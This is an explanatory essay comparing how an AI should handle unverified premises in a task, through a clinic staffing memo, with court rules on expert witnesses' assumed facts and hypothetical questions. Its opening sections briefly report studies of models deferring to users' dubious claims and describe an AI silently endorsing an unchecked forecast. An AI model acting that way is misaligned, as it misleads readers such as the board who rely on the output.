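# Unverified Assumptions in Instructions to AI, and the Court Rules for Expert Witnesses

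## Tasks that rest on an unverified assumption

An unverified assumption, or premise, is a statement that a task relies on but nobody has checked. Requests for work contain many of them. When someone gives the work to an AI system, an assumption can end up in the finished memo, report or code, where a reader who never saw the request may mistake it for a finding. Courts face a similar problem because expert witnesses often give opinions based on facts that they never observed and that a lawyer has asked them to assume. Courts therefore have rules on what experts must disclose about those facts and who has to prove them.

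Suppose the manager of a clinic with 50 nurses tells an AI that demand will rise 40% next year and asks for a memo to the board on hiring. Staffing scales with demand, so the AI calculates that the clinic will need 70 nurses and recommends hiring 20. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has checked the 40% figure, and if demand rises by only 10%, the clinic needs just 5 hires. The manager may have taken the figure from a consultant's forecast or extrapolated it from one busy spring, and the AI can't tell which from the request.

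The 40% is a material assumption, meaning that the result changes if it is false. Plenty of assumptions are not material. Suppose the manager adds that the new patients will come from a housing estate going up nearby. If they come from somewhere else and demand still rises 40%, the answer is still 20. (The housing estate may well matter to whether anyone should believe the 40%, but that is a separate question.)

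### Three ways to answer the manager

If the AI refuses to write the memo until somebody verifies the figure, the board loses a calculation that it could have rerun with any growth figure. The refusal also gives the board little protection, since the manager can write the memo alone and state the 40% as fact. Nobody can verify next year's patient numbers this year, so an AI that refused to use unverified forecasts could help with almost no planning.

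Or the AI could comply silently. The memo then opens with a line such as "Demand will rise 40% next year" and recommends 20 hires. This suits the manager at first, but it harms the board most, because its members cannot tell a researched forecast from a guess. If growth comes in at 10%, they have approved 15 nurses too many. It may also hurt the manager, since her name is on the memo and she can easily forget that the competent-looking analysis added no support for her own number.

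The remaining option is to write the memo and state the assumption. The memo would say that the clinic needs 20 more nurses if demand rises 40%, as management expects, but only 5 if it rises 10%, and that nobody has tested the forecast. This makes the manager's case somewhat less persuasive, because a board member will now ask where the 40% came from. The board also has to check the forecast itself, and knowing about the assumption helps only a little if it has no means of judging demand. These drawbacks seem small compared with paying 15 surplus nurses. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, a study of how far AI models defer to what their users seem to believe, make the general point that a model can be honest about a doubtful premise without refusing the task, by doing the work and being open about the uncertain claims in it.

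There is some evidence that stating an assumption can be a poor substitute for asking a question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined how deep research agents, AI systems that search many sources before writing a report, handled queries that left out key information. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead, and in three of the four conditions answer quality fell more in those runs than in runs where the agent showed no sign of noticing. The agents were not randomly assigned to state assumptions, so the queries that prompted them to do so may have been harder, but a stated assumption can still be wrong.

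In the clinic, a one-line question to the manager about where the 40% comes from might settle more than any amount of careful wording, though the manager may not have a good answer. Questions can also annoy the person being asked. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of how AI agents go about everyday tasks, gives the example of parents who want to limit a child's tablet use. Some will welcome being asked which device the child has, but others want a quick answer and will find the question a nuisance.

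### Where the assumption comes from

People sometimes stipulate an assumption for the sake of an exercise. Botas and colleagues imagine a user who has to defend school uniforms in a debate and asks for talking points. A model that just writes them has done nothing wrong. It is not being sycophantic, which would mean fitting what it says to what the user seems to believe or want. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gives an even simpler example. A model is given a passage about the Normans, and a user asks for the total population on the premise that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each, figures that do not appear in the passage. A model that answers 4,800 may only be reasoning from what the user told it to suppose, and Madiraju grants that going along with an asker's premise is cooperative in ordinary conversation.

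If the clinic manager wrote "for this budget exercise, assume 40%", she would be stipulating the figure. Madiraju contrasts premises from a user who is entitled to stipulate them with premises that reach a model from a search result, a software tool or another AI agent. A similar distinction applies here, because the manager can stipulate whatever she likes for her own planning, but the board hasn't agreed to the figure. Once she sends the memo, the exercise may be over, and its readers may not know that the 40% was only assumed for an exercise.

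The 40% in the manager's actual instruction is plausible but unchecked. Madiraju calls a premise "unsupported" when it appears in the question but not in the source the question is about, and adds that an unsupported premise need not be false. It would be a mistake to treat the manager's figure as an error, because clinics do sometimes grow by 40%, and she may have heard that a competitor across town is closing.

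Now suppose she attaches the consultant's forecast to her request, and it says 14%. Perhaps she misheard "fourteen" as "forty". The 40% is now a false premise, because the available evidence contradicts it. A conditional sentence is no longer much use to the board. A 40% rise would still call for 20 hires, but the attached forecast calls for 7. Botas and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a doctor tells a model that a patient's symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk" and asks for a report in favour of discharge. They argue that the model should correct the premise if it has grounds to think the doctor has misread the symptoms. They also found that models go along with dubious claims more readily inside a task than in conversation.

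If the chart were missing, the doctor's sentence would be worded the same, but it would be merely unchecked. Assumptions therefore can't be sorted by their wording, because the same sentence can change from one kind to another when someone opens an attachment.

The AI itself adds some assumptions to fill gaps in its instructions. The manager said nothing about nurses leaving, but to get from 50 nurses to 70 with 20 hires, the AI has to assume that all 50 stay. If 5 leave during the year, the clinic needs 25 hires. Song and colleagues describe a traveller who relies on public transport and receives a travel plan that assumes a car. The traveller might book a place to stay before finding out that the plan requires one. Models differ a good deal in whether they state the assumptions they add. An unstated assumption is harder to catch than the 40%, because the manager remembers typing the 40%,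 while nobody at the clinic decided that every nurse would stay.

### Conditional answers and endorsements

A memo that keeps the "if" gives a conditional answer, which commits the writer to a conclusion only if the stated assumption holds. *A Theory of Conditional Assertion* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2019) begins from a classic account of that commitment. On that account, someone who says that the clinic needs 20 nurses if demand rises 40% is committed to the figure of 20 once demand rises that much. If it never does, "our conditional affirmation is as if it had never been made". Edgington (1986) describes the same act as making a supposition and then asserting something within its scope, just as people give orders and ask questions within a supposition ("if he phones, what shall I say?").

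Philosophers dispute this theory of "if", and it is not among the dominant ones. On a rival view, the whole sentence is an assertion, true or false like any other. The board doesn't need to know which view is right, because the speaker has not asserted that demand will rise 40% on either view.

The speaker is committed to the claim that the 20 follows from the 40%. If 5 nurses are about to retire and the AI left them out, the conditional answer is wrong even when demand rises exactly 40%. The "if" covers only the assumption it names, not bad reasoning or other assumptions left unstated.

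An endorsement is wording that a competent reader would take as the writer's own support for a claim. "Demand will rise 40%" is an endorsement. "Since demand will rise 40%" is a less obvious one, because "since" presents the assumption as an accepted fact. "Management expects a 40% rise" attributes the figure to somebody else and leaves the writer's own view unclear. Endorsement therefore comes in degrees, and Botas and colleagues measure it by asking how much a person who wrote the sentence would pay for an imaginary ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true. Because the test depends on what a reader would gather from the text, it can be used on an AI's output without settling whether an AI believes things.

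People often use a claim without believing it. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is neither belief nor mere supposition. The clinic manager might be doing this. If running short of nurses is much worse than having a few too many, she can sensibly plan for a 40% rise in demand while privately expecting 25%. A board member who reads "demand will rise 40%" can't tell that the number includes a safety margin, and may add another.

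### Who does what in a trial

A trial separates work that the manager and the AI combine. The Federal Rules of Evidence, published by the U.S. Congress with amendments up to December 2024, require an ordinary witness in American federal courts to testify from personal knowledge. They allow the witness to give an opinion only if it is based on what he or she perceived and needs no specialised knowledge. For example, a pedestrian may say that a van was going fast.

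An expert, meaning a witness with special knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, has more freedom because the requirement of personal knowledge does not apply to the expert's opinion. An engineer who was not at the crossing may tell the court whether a van at 50 miles an hour could have stopped in time. Hunt (2025) writes in *Activity Level Testimony in U.S. Courts* that the law lets experts assume facts and give an opinion on them without asserting that the facts are true.

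Each side calls its own experts. A judge can also appoint one, but the parties can still bring theirs, so a jury may hear two engineers chosen and instructed by opposing lawyers. The lawyer picks the figure of 50 miles an hour. The judge controls what the jury hears. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a reference work for courts, describes the judge as a "gatekeeper" who, if one side objects to an expert, admits the opinion only after the side offering it has shown that it is more likely than not reliable.

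The fact-finder (the jury, or the judge in a trial without one) decides how fast the van was really going, and the engineer's opinion does not settle it. Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 220. Experts* (2025), jurors should consider whether the assumed facts are true when they decide how much weight to give the opinion.

In the clinic, the manager plays the role of the lawyer, the AI that of the engineer, and the board that of the jury. Nobody acts as the judge, and no opposing side presents a forecast of 10%.

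An expert witness and an AI are comparable because both work from premises supplied by whoever instructs them, and both have an audience that may defer to them. Courts take this risk seriously enough that federal opinions cited by the National Academies warn trial judges against even calling a witness an "expert", in case the word gives the witness undue influence.

American rule-makers have considered applying the court rules for expert witnesses to AI output that a party offers as evidence. A proposed Rule 707 would have covered such output when it was "tantamount to an expert opinion". The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance it, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version is now more than three years from taking effect.

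## How an expert witness answers a hypothetical question

A hypothetical question asks an expert witness to assume certain facts and give an opinion based on them. Lawyers have used it for more than two centuries to get opinions from people who did not see the events in dispute.

### From the question to the verdict

Suppose the engineer who was not at the crossing testifies for the van's driver, who says that nobody could have avoided the accident. The driver's lawyer asks her to assume that the van was doing 50 miles an hour, that the road was dry, and that a pedestrian stepped out 130 feet ahead. He then asks if she has an opinion, based on those facts, about whether the van could have stopped. If she says yes, he asks what it is. *The Bases of Expert Opinions*, a teaching note on a Harvard University site, gives this as the typical form of a hypothetical question.

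*The Use of Hypothetical Questions in Criminal Cases* (1977), a guide for trial lawyers, lists the preliminary question as a requirement. The question lets the expert say that the assumed facts are not enough to support an opinion. If the lawyer forgot to mention whether the road was wet, the engineer could properly answer that she has no opinion. Preparation should make that answer rare. A training course from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, teaches experts that they and the lawyer may draw up a list of hypothetical questions beforehand.

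The engineer answers that a van at that speed needs about 175 feet to stop, so it could not have stopped in time. She has not said whether the pedestrian really stepped out 130 feet ahead. The driver's lawyer has to prove that distance with other evidence, such as a bystander's testimony or camera footage. According to the 1977 guide, a lawyer may assume any fact that the evidence tends to establish, even if other evidence conflicts with it, but may not assume a fact that no evidence supports.

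The pedestrian's lawyer can now change the facts by asking the engineer to assume that the pedestrian stepped out 200 feet ahead, and she has to agree that an alert driver could have stopped. In a similar example from the teaching note, the cross-examiner asks a doctor to suppose that a car hit someone at 10 miles an hour instead of 30. The National Institute of Justice warns experts about this technique, in which the cross-examiner puts facts into the question that could lead them to the opposite conclusion.

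At the end, the jurors decide where the pedestrian was. If they decide on 130 feet, the engineer's first opinion applies, and they can consider whether they trust it. If they decide on 200 feet, that opinion doesn't help the driver, and her answer on cross-examination counts against him. Rosenthal's *The Development of the Use of Expert Testimony* (1935) states the general principle that an opinion is pertinent only if the assumed facts match those the jury finds.

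Jurors may also settle on a distance that neither lawyer mentioned, say 160 feet. Under *People v. Vang* (2011), a decision that the Judicial Council of California cites beneath its standard instruction, the jury then has to decide how much the difference between the real facts and the assumed ones matters. That is easy here because the engineer said the van needed 175 feet. If she had answered only that it could not have stopped, the jurors would have had to guess whether another 30 feet would have been enough.

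### The surveyors in *Beckwith v. Sydebotham*

An expert's assumptions were not always stated in court. Rosenthal describes a witchcraft trial of 1665 at which Sir Thomas Browne, the most distinguished physician of his day, heard the witnesses and looked at three supposed victims in court. He gave his opinion that they were bewitched, and nobody set out which parts of the testimony he was relying on.

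By the eighteenth century each side was calling its own experts, and courts began to ask for more detail. When Earl Ferrers stood trial for murder in 1760, he asked a doctor whether any of the circumstances that the witnesses had proved were symptoms of lunacy. The Attorney General objected that the question was too general, and Ferrers went on to ask about particular acts. In 1806, at Lord Melville's trial for misappropriating public funds, the prosecution called an accountant to calculate the gains from the money. One lord described this as "a mere hypothetical question" about an arithmetical result. The Lord Chancellor added that if the court later rejected the data, it would have to reject the calculation too. The accountant's task was much like that of an AI working out how many nurses a 40% rise in demand would require.

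In *Williams v. Illinois*, Justice Alito (2012) cites a case from the following year, *Beckwith v. Sydebotham*, as an early example of the hypothetical method. (*Williams* divided the US Supreme Court over an expert's reliance on another laboratory's DNA results, and Alito wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices behind the result but not a majority.) One party in *Beckwith* wanted to prove that a ship, the *Earl of Wycombe*, was seaworthy. It called several eminent surveyors who had never seen the ship and asked for their opinion on assumed facts about it.

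The other side objected that nobody knew those facts to be true. Lord Ellenborough, the judge, admitted the opinions anyway. Seaworthiness was a matter of skill or science, and the surveyors knew far more about it than the jurors and might be able to help them.

He did recognize that jurors who heard eminent surveyors reason from a set of facts might wrongly take those facts as true. He answered that the opposing lawyer could ask the same surveyors what they would think if the other side's version were true. If the party calling the surveyors then failed to prove its own version, "their opinion might not go for much; but still it was admissible evidence".

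A surveyor who says "seaworthy" on one set of facts and "unseaworthy" on another shows that he knows nothing about this particular ship. If he says "seaworthy" both times, the disputed facts make no difference to his opinion, and a juror who accepts the wrong ones does little harm. The remedy helps, but it works only if the opponent has a rival version of the facts and thinks to put it to the witness. By then, the jurors have already heard the opinion once, based on the assumptions of the party that called the surveyors.

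### What judges tell the jury

A judge can also warn the jurors directly. The U.S. Supreme Court approved such a warning in *Forsyth v. Doolittle* (1887), a dispute about fees. Caroline Forsyth owned 8,000 acres in Indiana, about sixteen miles from Chicago, with unpaid taxes and a $163,000 mortgage that she could not pay. She and her husband hired the plaintiffs to help, promising pay that would be "large, liberal, and generous". Within nine months the plaintiffs had fought off the foreclosure and sold the land for a million dollars, but the Forsyths then contested the bill.

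At the trial, witnesses experienced in such work estimated what the plaintiffs' services were worth. They had not watched the plaintiffs do the work. Lawyers put long statements to them on five subjects and asked them to assume the plaintiffs had done what the statements described.

The trial judge told the jurors that these questions were not evidence but "mere statements" of what the party asking them claimed to have proved. He said the value of the answers depended "largely, if not wholly" on whether the proof supported those statements, and that if it did not, the answers were "entitled to no weight". Even if it did, the jurors did not have to accept the witnesses' estimates and had to set the amount themselves from all the testimony. They awarded $40,000, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand.

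"No weight" is too severe for some cases, perhaps including this one. Among other things, the plaintiffs had settled the claim of a man named Horne, who was demanding $50,000 for negotiating an earlier sale. If the jurors had believed everything in the statements except the part about Horne, an estimate covering everything would have been somewhat too high, but it would still have given them some idea of the value of the rest.

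California courts take the milder view. Under *Lysick v. Walcom* (1968), another decision that the Judicial Council cites, a judge should not tell jurors that they may reject an entire opinion because one assumption is false. Jurors should decide how much the false assumption weakens the opinion. However, the three-sentence standard instruction, CACI 220, tells them to consider whether the assumed facts are true, but not what to do if some are false.

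New Mexico's instruction 14-5051, *Hypothetical questions*, is more careful than California's. Jurors are to "find from all the evidence" whether the assumed facts have been proved, while in California they are asked only to consider the matter. Its text on failed assumptions follows *Lysick* almost word for word. Unlike California's, it also states that a judge who permits a hypothetical question has not ruled that the assumed facts are true. This seems worth telling jurors, because someone with no legal training could easily suppose that a judge would stop a lawyer from reciting facts that nobody had established.

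New Mexico juries are not supposed to hear any of this, because the use note beneath the text reads "No instruction on this subject shall be given." The note gives no reason, but the drafters may have thought that jurors can work the point out for themselves, or that a special instruction would give hypothetical questions too much prominence. Either way, any warning has to come from the lawyers. In the earlier *Forsyth* case, by contrast, the Supreme Court answered a complaint about the hypothetical statements partly by pointing to the "especial care" with which the trial court had explained to jurors that the statements were only assumptions.

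### The arithmetic of an assumed fact

A little probability shows how much of the work is left after the expert has answered. Let C be the conclusion that the ship was seaworthy, and let A be the claim that the facts put to the surveyors are true. Then

P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

where P(C|A) means the probability of C supposing that A is true. The surveyors in *Beckwith* gave no percentages, so the numbers here are only for illustration. Say that a ship with the assumed history would be seaworthy with probability 0.9. A juror who has heard the other evidence thinks the assumed history is as likely to be true as not, which makes P(A) 0.5. If it is false, she thinks the chance that the ship was seaworthy is only 0.2. The probability that the ship was seaworthy is then

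0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

The surveyors have supplied only the 0.9. They have no evidence about what happened to this ship, so their opinion should not change the juror's 0.5. Lord Ellenborough worried, in effect, that it would. A juror who treats the assumed facts as settled because eminent men reasoned from them will arrive at 0.9 instead of 0.55.

The difference can decide a case. In most civil trials, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not, and 0.55 is barely enough. If the juror's confidence in the assumed facts drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the result drops to 0.48 and the party loses, even though the surveyors' opinions haven't changed.

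Jurors are most likely to lack the 0.2. When the surveyors have answered only the first lawyer's question, nobody has told the jury how likely it is that a ship with a different history would be seaworthy. For a juror who has no idea, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the probability that the ship was seaworthy could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. Cross-examination on the other side's facts narrows that range, so it is useful beyond its effect on the jury's attention. Some uncertainty remains because "not A" also includes histories that neither side has put forward.

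If the jurors are sure that the assumed facts are false, P(A) is 0 and the 0.9 drops out of the sum. They are left with 0.2, which is based on whatever else they have heard. In that sense, the 1887 judge was right to say that the answers would deserve no weight. The *Lysick* approach makes more sense when A consists of several separate facts and only a minor one is false, because the surveyors might still have said about 0.9 without that fact.

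If a hypothetical question contains five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 59%. With ten, it is about 35%. An expert's answer to a long, detailed question is therefore less likely to fit what happened than an answer to a short one, even though the long question may sound better founded.

Real jurors don't calculate like this. The formula also leaves out the jury's decision whether to credit the expert's opinion, which the *Vang* court said must come first. A juror who thinks the surveyors are careless, or favour the side that called them, may lower their 0.9 before she considers the facts.

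### A closing speech in the middle of the trial

The worst complaints about hypothetical questions are about the lawyers who write them, because they can include only the facts that help their side. If the road at the crossing ran uphill, the van would have stopped in a shorter distance, so the driver's lawyer has a reason to leave out the slope.

Courts only loosely restrict which facts a lawyer may leave out of a hypothetical question. The 1977 guide calls a question improper if it omits a material fact that nobody disputes. California's authorities likewise forbid leaving out essential material facts, but allow the lawyer "considerable latitude" over the rest. In the Illinois appeal *Parker v. Crane Co* (1914), Justice Barnes held that a party does not have to assume every fact in evidence that may bear on the answer. The other side can supply missing facts on cross-examination, but the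 pedestrian's lawyer can do this only if they know about the slope and realise that it matters.

Length is a problem partly because the rules on omissions lead lawyers who fear an objection to include everything that might be material. The Forsyths complained about the length of the statements in their case, as the trial judge had. The Supreme Court replied that complicated transactions need long descriptions, that the witnesses had not seemed confused, and that the matter was largely for the trial judge to control. Later lawyers asked much longer questions. *The Bases of Expert Opinions* mentions one that filled nearly a hundred pages of transcript, and asks how likely it is that the jury understood it or even stayed awake.

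A lawyer who recites his version of the facts to an expert also recites it to the jury. He can choose the order of the facts, show which ones he thinks matter, and do it again with the next expert. The Advisory Committee that drafted the federal *Rules of Evidence* wrote in its note to Rule 705 that hypothetical questions had drawn a great deal of criticism for encouraging partisan bias, for "affording an opportunity for summing up in the middle of the case", and for being complex and slow. Some lawyers regard the summing up as part of the purpose. The 1977 guide lists "a lucid summary of all favorable points in the questioner's case" among the main purposes of hypothetical questions.

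John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, criticized the hypothetical question more harshly than the Committee did. In a passage that Rosenthal quotes, he wrote that it was "misused by the clumsy and abused by the clever" and had in practice led to "intolerable obstruction of truth". Wigmore objected to what trial lawyers had done with the requirement, but he admired its logic and called it "one of the few truly scientific features of the rules of Evidence".

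A hypothetical question requires the lawyer to state every premise aloud. The alternative is to let an expert sit through the trial and then ask for an opinion on all the evidence. In *M'Naghten's Case* (1843), English judges considered whether a doctor who had sat through the trial could be asked about the defendant's state of mind. Such a doctor has to decide for himself which witnesses to believe, and Mr Justice Maule pointed out that nobody else can tell which conclusions of fact his opinion rests on. Maule would still have allowed the question, because courts often had. The other judges doubted that it was proper where the facts were in dispute.

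New York's highest court gave a fuller explanation in *People v. McElvaine* (1890), after a doctor had answered a question about a defendant's sanity based on "the whole testimony" of both sides. Suppose the jurors decide that a certain fact has not been proved. Unless the doctor said which facts he used, they cannot tell whether his opinion depends on that one and should be discounted. In terms of the formula, they know the 0.9 but not what A is. When the lawyer states the facts in the question, the jurors can check each one and notice what he has left out.

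That is reason enough to state the premises somewhere, but it does not justify a hundred pages of them. A hypothetical question also does not reveal every assumption behind the answer. The engineer may have assumed that the van's brakes were sound, and if the lawyer never mentioned brakes, the jury will learn of that assumption only if somebody asks her.

Wigmore proposed that courts stop requiring hypothetical questions and leave their use to the trial judge's discretion, except on cross-examination. In 1937 the Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, who draft model statutes for the states, proposed an act that dropped the requirement to state the underlying facts before an expert's opinion. The federal rules adopted in 1975 also usually let experts give an opinion without this step. Lawyers may still choose the hypothetical form and use it to sum up their case mid-trial if the judge lets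 them.

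## What experts must disclose about their assumptions

Once a lawyer no longer has to state the assumed facts in a question, the other side and the fact-finder need another way to learn them. American federal courts mostly rely on the opposing lawyer to ask about them, while English and Australian courts require the expert to write them down first.

### Disclosure on demand

Rule 705 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert give an opinion and the reasons for it without first testifying to the underlying facts or data, unless the judge orders otherwise. The expert may have to disclose those facts or data on cross-examination. The engineer in the van case can therefore tell the jury straight away that the driver could not have stopped. The jurors may hear about the 50 miles an hour and the 130 feet only if the pedestrian's lawyer asks.

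The Advisory Committee that drafted the rule expected the complaint that this is unfair to the cross-examiner, who must do work the other side used to do. It answered that he need not bring out any facts "except those unfavorable to the opinion". The committee admitted that this answer assumes he knows those facts before cross-examination, so it relied on separate rules for discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other information about its case.

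Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the main discovery rule, requires an expert hired to testify to sign a written report, normally at least 90 days before trial. The report must contain every opinion the expert will give, "the basis and reasons for them", and the facts or data the expert considered in forming them. The other side can then question the expert under oath at a deposition. If a party leaves something out, it usually can't use that information at trial unless it had a good excuse or the omission did no harm.

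"Considered" covers more than "relied on". If the driver's lawyer gives the engineer a bystander's statement that the van was doing 60, and she reads it and decides the bystander was wrong, her report must still disclose the statement. An earlier version of the rule required disclosure of "data or other information". *What You Need to Know About the Changes to the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Taft, explains that rule-makers chose "facts or data" to exclude the lawyer's own theories from disclosure, but still wanted the phrase read broadly.

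Since 2010 the rule has also protected most of what a lawyer and an expert write or say to each other. The other side can still find out the expert's pay, the facts or data that the lawyer supplied and the expert considered, and the assumptions that the lawyer supplied and the expert relied on. The committee's note gives an example of such an assumption: a lawyer tells an expert to assume that certain testimony is true, or that another expert's conclusions are correct.

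The pedestrian's lawyer is entitled to know if the driver's lawyer told the engineer to assume a dry road and she did. He is not entitled to know if they also discussed how a wet road would change the stopping distance and she never used it, because the committee's note puts general talk about hypothetical facts outside the exception. This lets lawyers test ideas freely, but it can hide why an expert ended up with one assumption and not another, since a lawyer who has heard the answers for both roads knows which one to ask her to assume.

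The written report goes to the opposing party, but jurors do not normally read it, because it is an out-of-court statement. They learn about an assumption only if a lawyer raises it. This works well when an assumption favours one side and the other can attack it, but badly when both sides' experts have assumed the same thing. If both sides' engineers used the same textbook figure for a driver's reaction time, neither lawyer can attack it without damaging their own witness, and the jury may never hear that it was an assumption.

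The same problem is worse at the clinic. An AI might tell the manager in the chat that it used her 40% figure, but not say so in the memo. It would then have disclosed the assumption only to the person who supplied it, and the board has no lawyer to ask about it.

### States with stricter rules

Several American states have kept Rule 705's basic design but changed who can require an expert to disclose the facts first. In North Carolina, if the opposing party asks, the expert must disclose the underlying facts before giving the opinion, either in front of the jury or in a preliminary examination. According to the UNC School of Government's *Underlying Facts/Data*, a guide for the state's prosecutors, a general objection to the testimony does not count as such a request.

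The guide advises prosecutors to bring out the facts first, even if nobody asks, because a conclusion sounds more convincing after the research and testing. It also suggests asking the expert what could have undermined the result, such as a tainted sample, and then showing that none of it happened. Both suggestions are about persuasion, but they also give a lawyer with well-supported assumptions a reason to disclose them voluntarily, and a lawyer with weak ones a reason to wait and see if the opponent notices.

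The Texas Rules of Evidence let the opponent question the expert about the underlying facts before the jury hears the opinion. A judge may allow this in a civil case and must allow it in a criminal one. The questioning takes place outside the jury's hearing, so it helps the lawyer practice for cross-examination but doesn't directly inform the jurors.

Louisiana requires the most disclosure. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Disclosure of facts or data underlying expert opinion* (1988), every expert in a criminal case "must state the facts upon which his opinion is based". The one exception is facts from evidence that the jury would not otherwise be allowed to hear, which only cross-examination can bring out.

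That exception exists because disclosure can also do harm, since an expert who explains an opinion may repeat things that nobody has proved. Massachusetts law guards against this more than Louisiana law does. The Massachusetts Guide to Evidence (2025) cites decisions that stop a prosecution expert from describing, on direct examination, facts that are not in evidence. Only the defendant can raise those facts. The state's highest court adopted the rule because it considered cross-examination "an adequate safeguard", but a defence lawyer may well prefer not to ask about them, which leaves the jury with very little idea what the opinion is based on.

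### Disclosure first in England

English civil cases seldom have a jury, so a judge usually decides the facts. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, experts normally give evidence in a written report, so the judge sees the assumptions in it even if nobody asks about them. Part 35 also requires experts to help the court, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them.

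Much of this comes from a shipping case. The *Ikarian Reefer* ran aground off Sierra Leone in 1985 and caught fire. Her owners claimed on the insurance, and the insurers replied that the owners had arranged both the grounding and the fire. At the trial in 1993, Mr Justice Cresswell thought that some of the expert witnesses had misunderstood their job and had made the case longer as a result, so he set out a list of their duties. (He found for the owners. The Court of Appeal reversed him on that, but courts still cite the list.)

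Cresswell's list requires experts to state "the facts or assumption" on which an opinion is based, and not to leave out material facts that could count against it. If the driver's lawyer omits the slope of the road, the engineer must still consider it if she knows about it, even if the lawyer would prefer that she didn't. An expert who has too little data to research a question properly must say so and describe the opinion as provisional.

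The practice direction that supplements Part 35 turned much of this into requirements for the report. Among other things, the expert must:

- set out the substance of all facts and instructions that are material to the opinions or that the opinions are based on;
- make clear which of the facts are within the expert's own knowledge;
- summarise the range of opinion, where there is one, and give reasons for the expert's own view;
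- state any qualification without which the expert could not give the opinion.

The expert then signs a statement confirming that the facts within her own knowledge are true and that the opinions are her true and complete professional opinions. For the remaining facts, she confirms only that she has made clear they are not within her own knowledge. An engineer who writes that the van was doing 50, without adding that she got the figure from the driver's solicitor, has therefore broken a rule even if the figure is right. A false statement made without an honest belief in its truth can lead to proceedings for contempt of court.

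English court rules require an expert's report to state the substance of all material instructions, written or oral. The court will not order disclosure of a specific document containing those instructions, or let the other side question the expert about them, unless there are reasonable grounds to think the statement is inaccurate or incomplete. Without this limit, lawyers would be reluctant to write frankly to an expert, because their opponents could read every letter. But the arrangement depends on the expert's honesty, since an opponent who has only the statement may find it hard to show that something is missing.

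The other side can also put written questions to the expert to clarify her report, and her answers become part of it. If she assumed the brakes were sound but forgot to say so, her answer to a one-line question can reveal the assumption months before the trial.

### An opinion for each version of the facts

An expert who states an assumption shows the judge what the opinion depends on, but not what the expert would think if the assumption were wrong. The Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, addresses this in its 2014 guidance on instructing experts, which says that where material facts are in dispute, experts should give a separate opinion on each version put forward.

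The engineer's report would then cover both 130 feet and 200 feet, without waiting for the pedestrian's lawyer to ask about the second. This is like giving both the 0.9 and the 0.2 in the surveyors' example.

The guidance also tells experts not to favour one disputed version of events over another unless their own expertise makes one improbable, in which case they may say so and should give reasons. If the dent in the van's bonnet could only have come from an impact at more than 40 miles an hour, the engineer can say that the driver's claim to have braked to 20 is improbable. If she merely finds the driver more believable than the pedestrian, she should not say so, because judging a witness's honesty is the judge's job and outside her expertise as an engineer.

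Giving a separate opinion for each version of the facts becomes impractical as more facts are disputed. Four disputed facts with two versions each produce 16 combinations, and few judges would want 16 opinions. An expert can often do better by stating the point at which the answer changes, such as the engineer's 175 feet. Some opinions have no such threshold. For example, a psychiatrist can't give a number of symptoms above which a testator lacked the capacity to make a will.

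### Australia's link between assumptions and reasoning

An expert can list every assumption and still leave a reader unable to see how the conclusion follows from them. In *Makita v Sprowles* (2001), a woman sued her employer after slipping on stairs at work. A physicist reported that the stairs were slippery, and the trial judge accepted his evidence, which nobody had called an expert to contradict. The New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the judge's decision.

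Justice Heydon's judgment requires an expert to identify the facts on which an opinion rests. The expert must prove any facts they observed, but facts they assumed or accepted must be proved in another way. The expert must also explain how their specialised knowledge applies to those facts to produce the opinion. Without that explanation, a judge cannot test the opinion and can only trust the expert.

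The clinic memo could fail this test while passing the English one. The sentence "assuming 40% growth, the clinic should hire 20 nurses" states the growth assumption but leaves out the step from 40% to 20, which is that staffing scales with demand. A board member who knows that the night shift has spare capacity could correct the figure, but only if the memo shows that step.

Australian courts have since put the disclosure duties into an expert witness code of conduct. The New South Wales version requires the report to state the assumptions and material facts on which *each* opinion is based. This is more useful than one list at the front, because a reader who learns that an assumption is false can see which opinions depend on it. The expert must say how far an opinion involves accepting someone else's, and whether any opinion is not a concluded one because of insufficient research or data.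 The expert must also declare that they have made all the inquiries they think desirable and appropriate, apart from any identified in the report. An expert therefore can't accept a lawyer's assumption without considering whether to check it, although the code lets the expert judge how much checking is appropriate.

All these rules put some burden on the reader. A long list of assumptions can hide the one that matters, and an expert who fears criticism has good reason to include trivial ones. The English practice direction partly prevents this by limiting the requirement to *material* facts and instructions.

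### Uncertain assumptions and false ones

American property appraisers must separate assumptions that might be true from assumptions known to be false. The English and Australian rules do not require experts to do this. The appraisers' professional code, the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), calls the first kind an extraordinary assumption if it concerns something uncertain and could change the appraiser's conclusions if it proved false. It calls the second kind a hypothetical condition, which the appraiser adopts for the analysis despite knowing that it is contrary to fact.

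A bank is considering a loan to build a house on an empty plot and needs to know what the finished property will be worth. Construction should take six months. If the appraiser values the property as of today, as if the house were already built, the house is a hypothetical condition because it plainly does not exist. If the appraiser values it as of six months from now, the finished house is an extraordinary assumption because the builders may not be done by then. The two figures may be close, but a reader who confuses them could lose money by paying today for a house that has not been built.

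The code requires an appraiser to have a reasonable basis for an extraordinary assumption. A hypothetical condition is known to be false, so the appraiser instead needs a purpose for using it, such as a legal requirement or a useful comparison. For example, a court deciding how much a landowner should be paid for a strip of land taken for a new road may want to know what the land would be worth if nobody were building the road.

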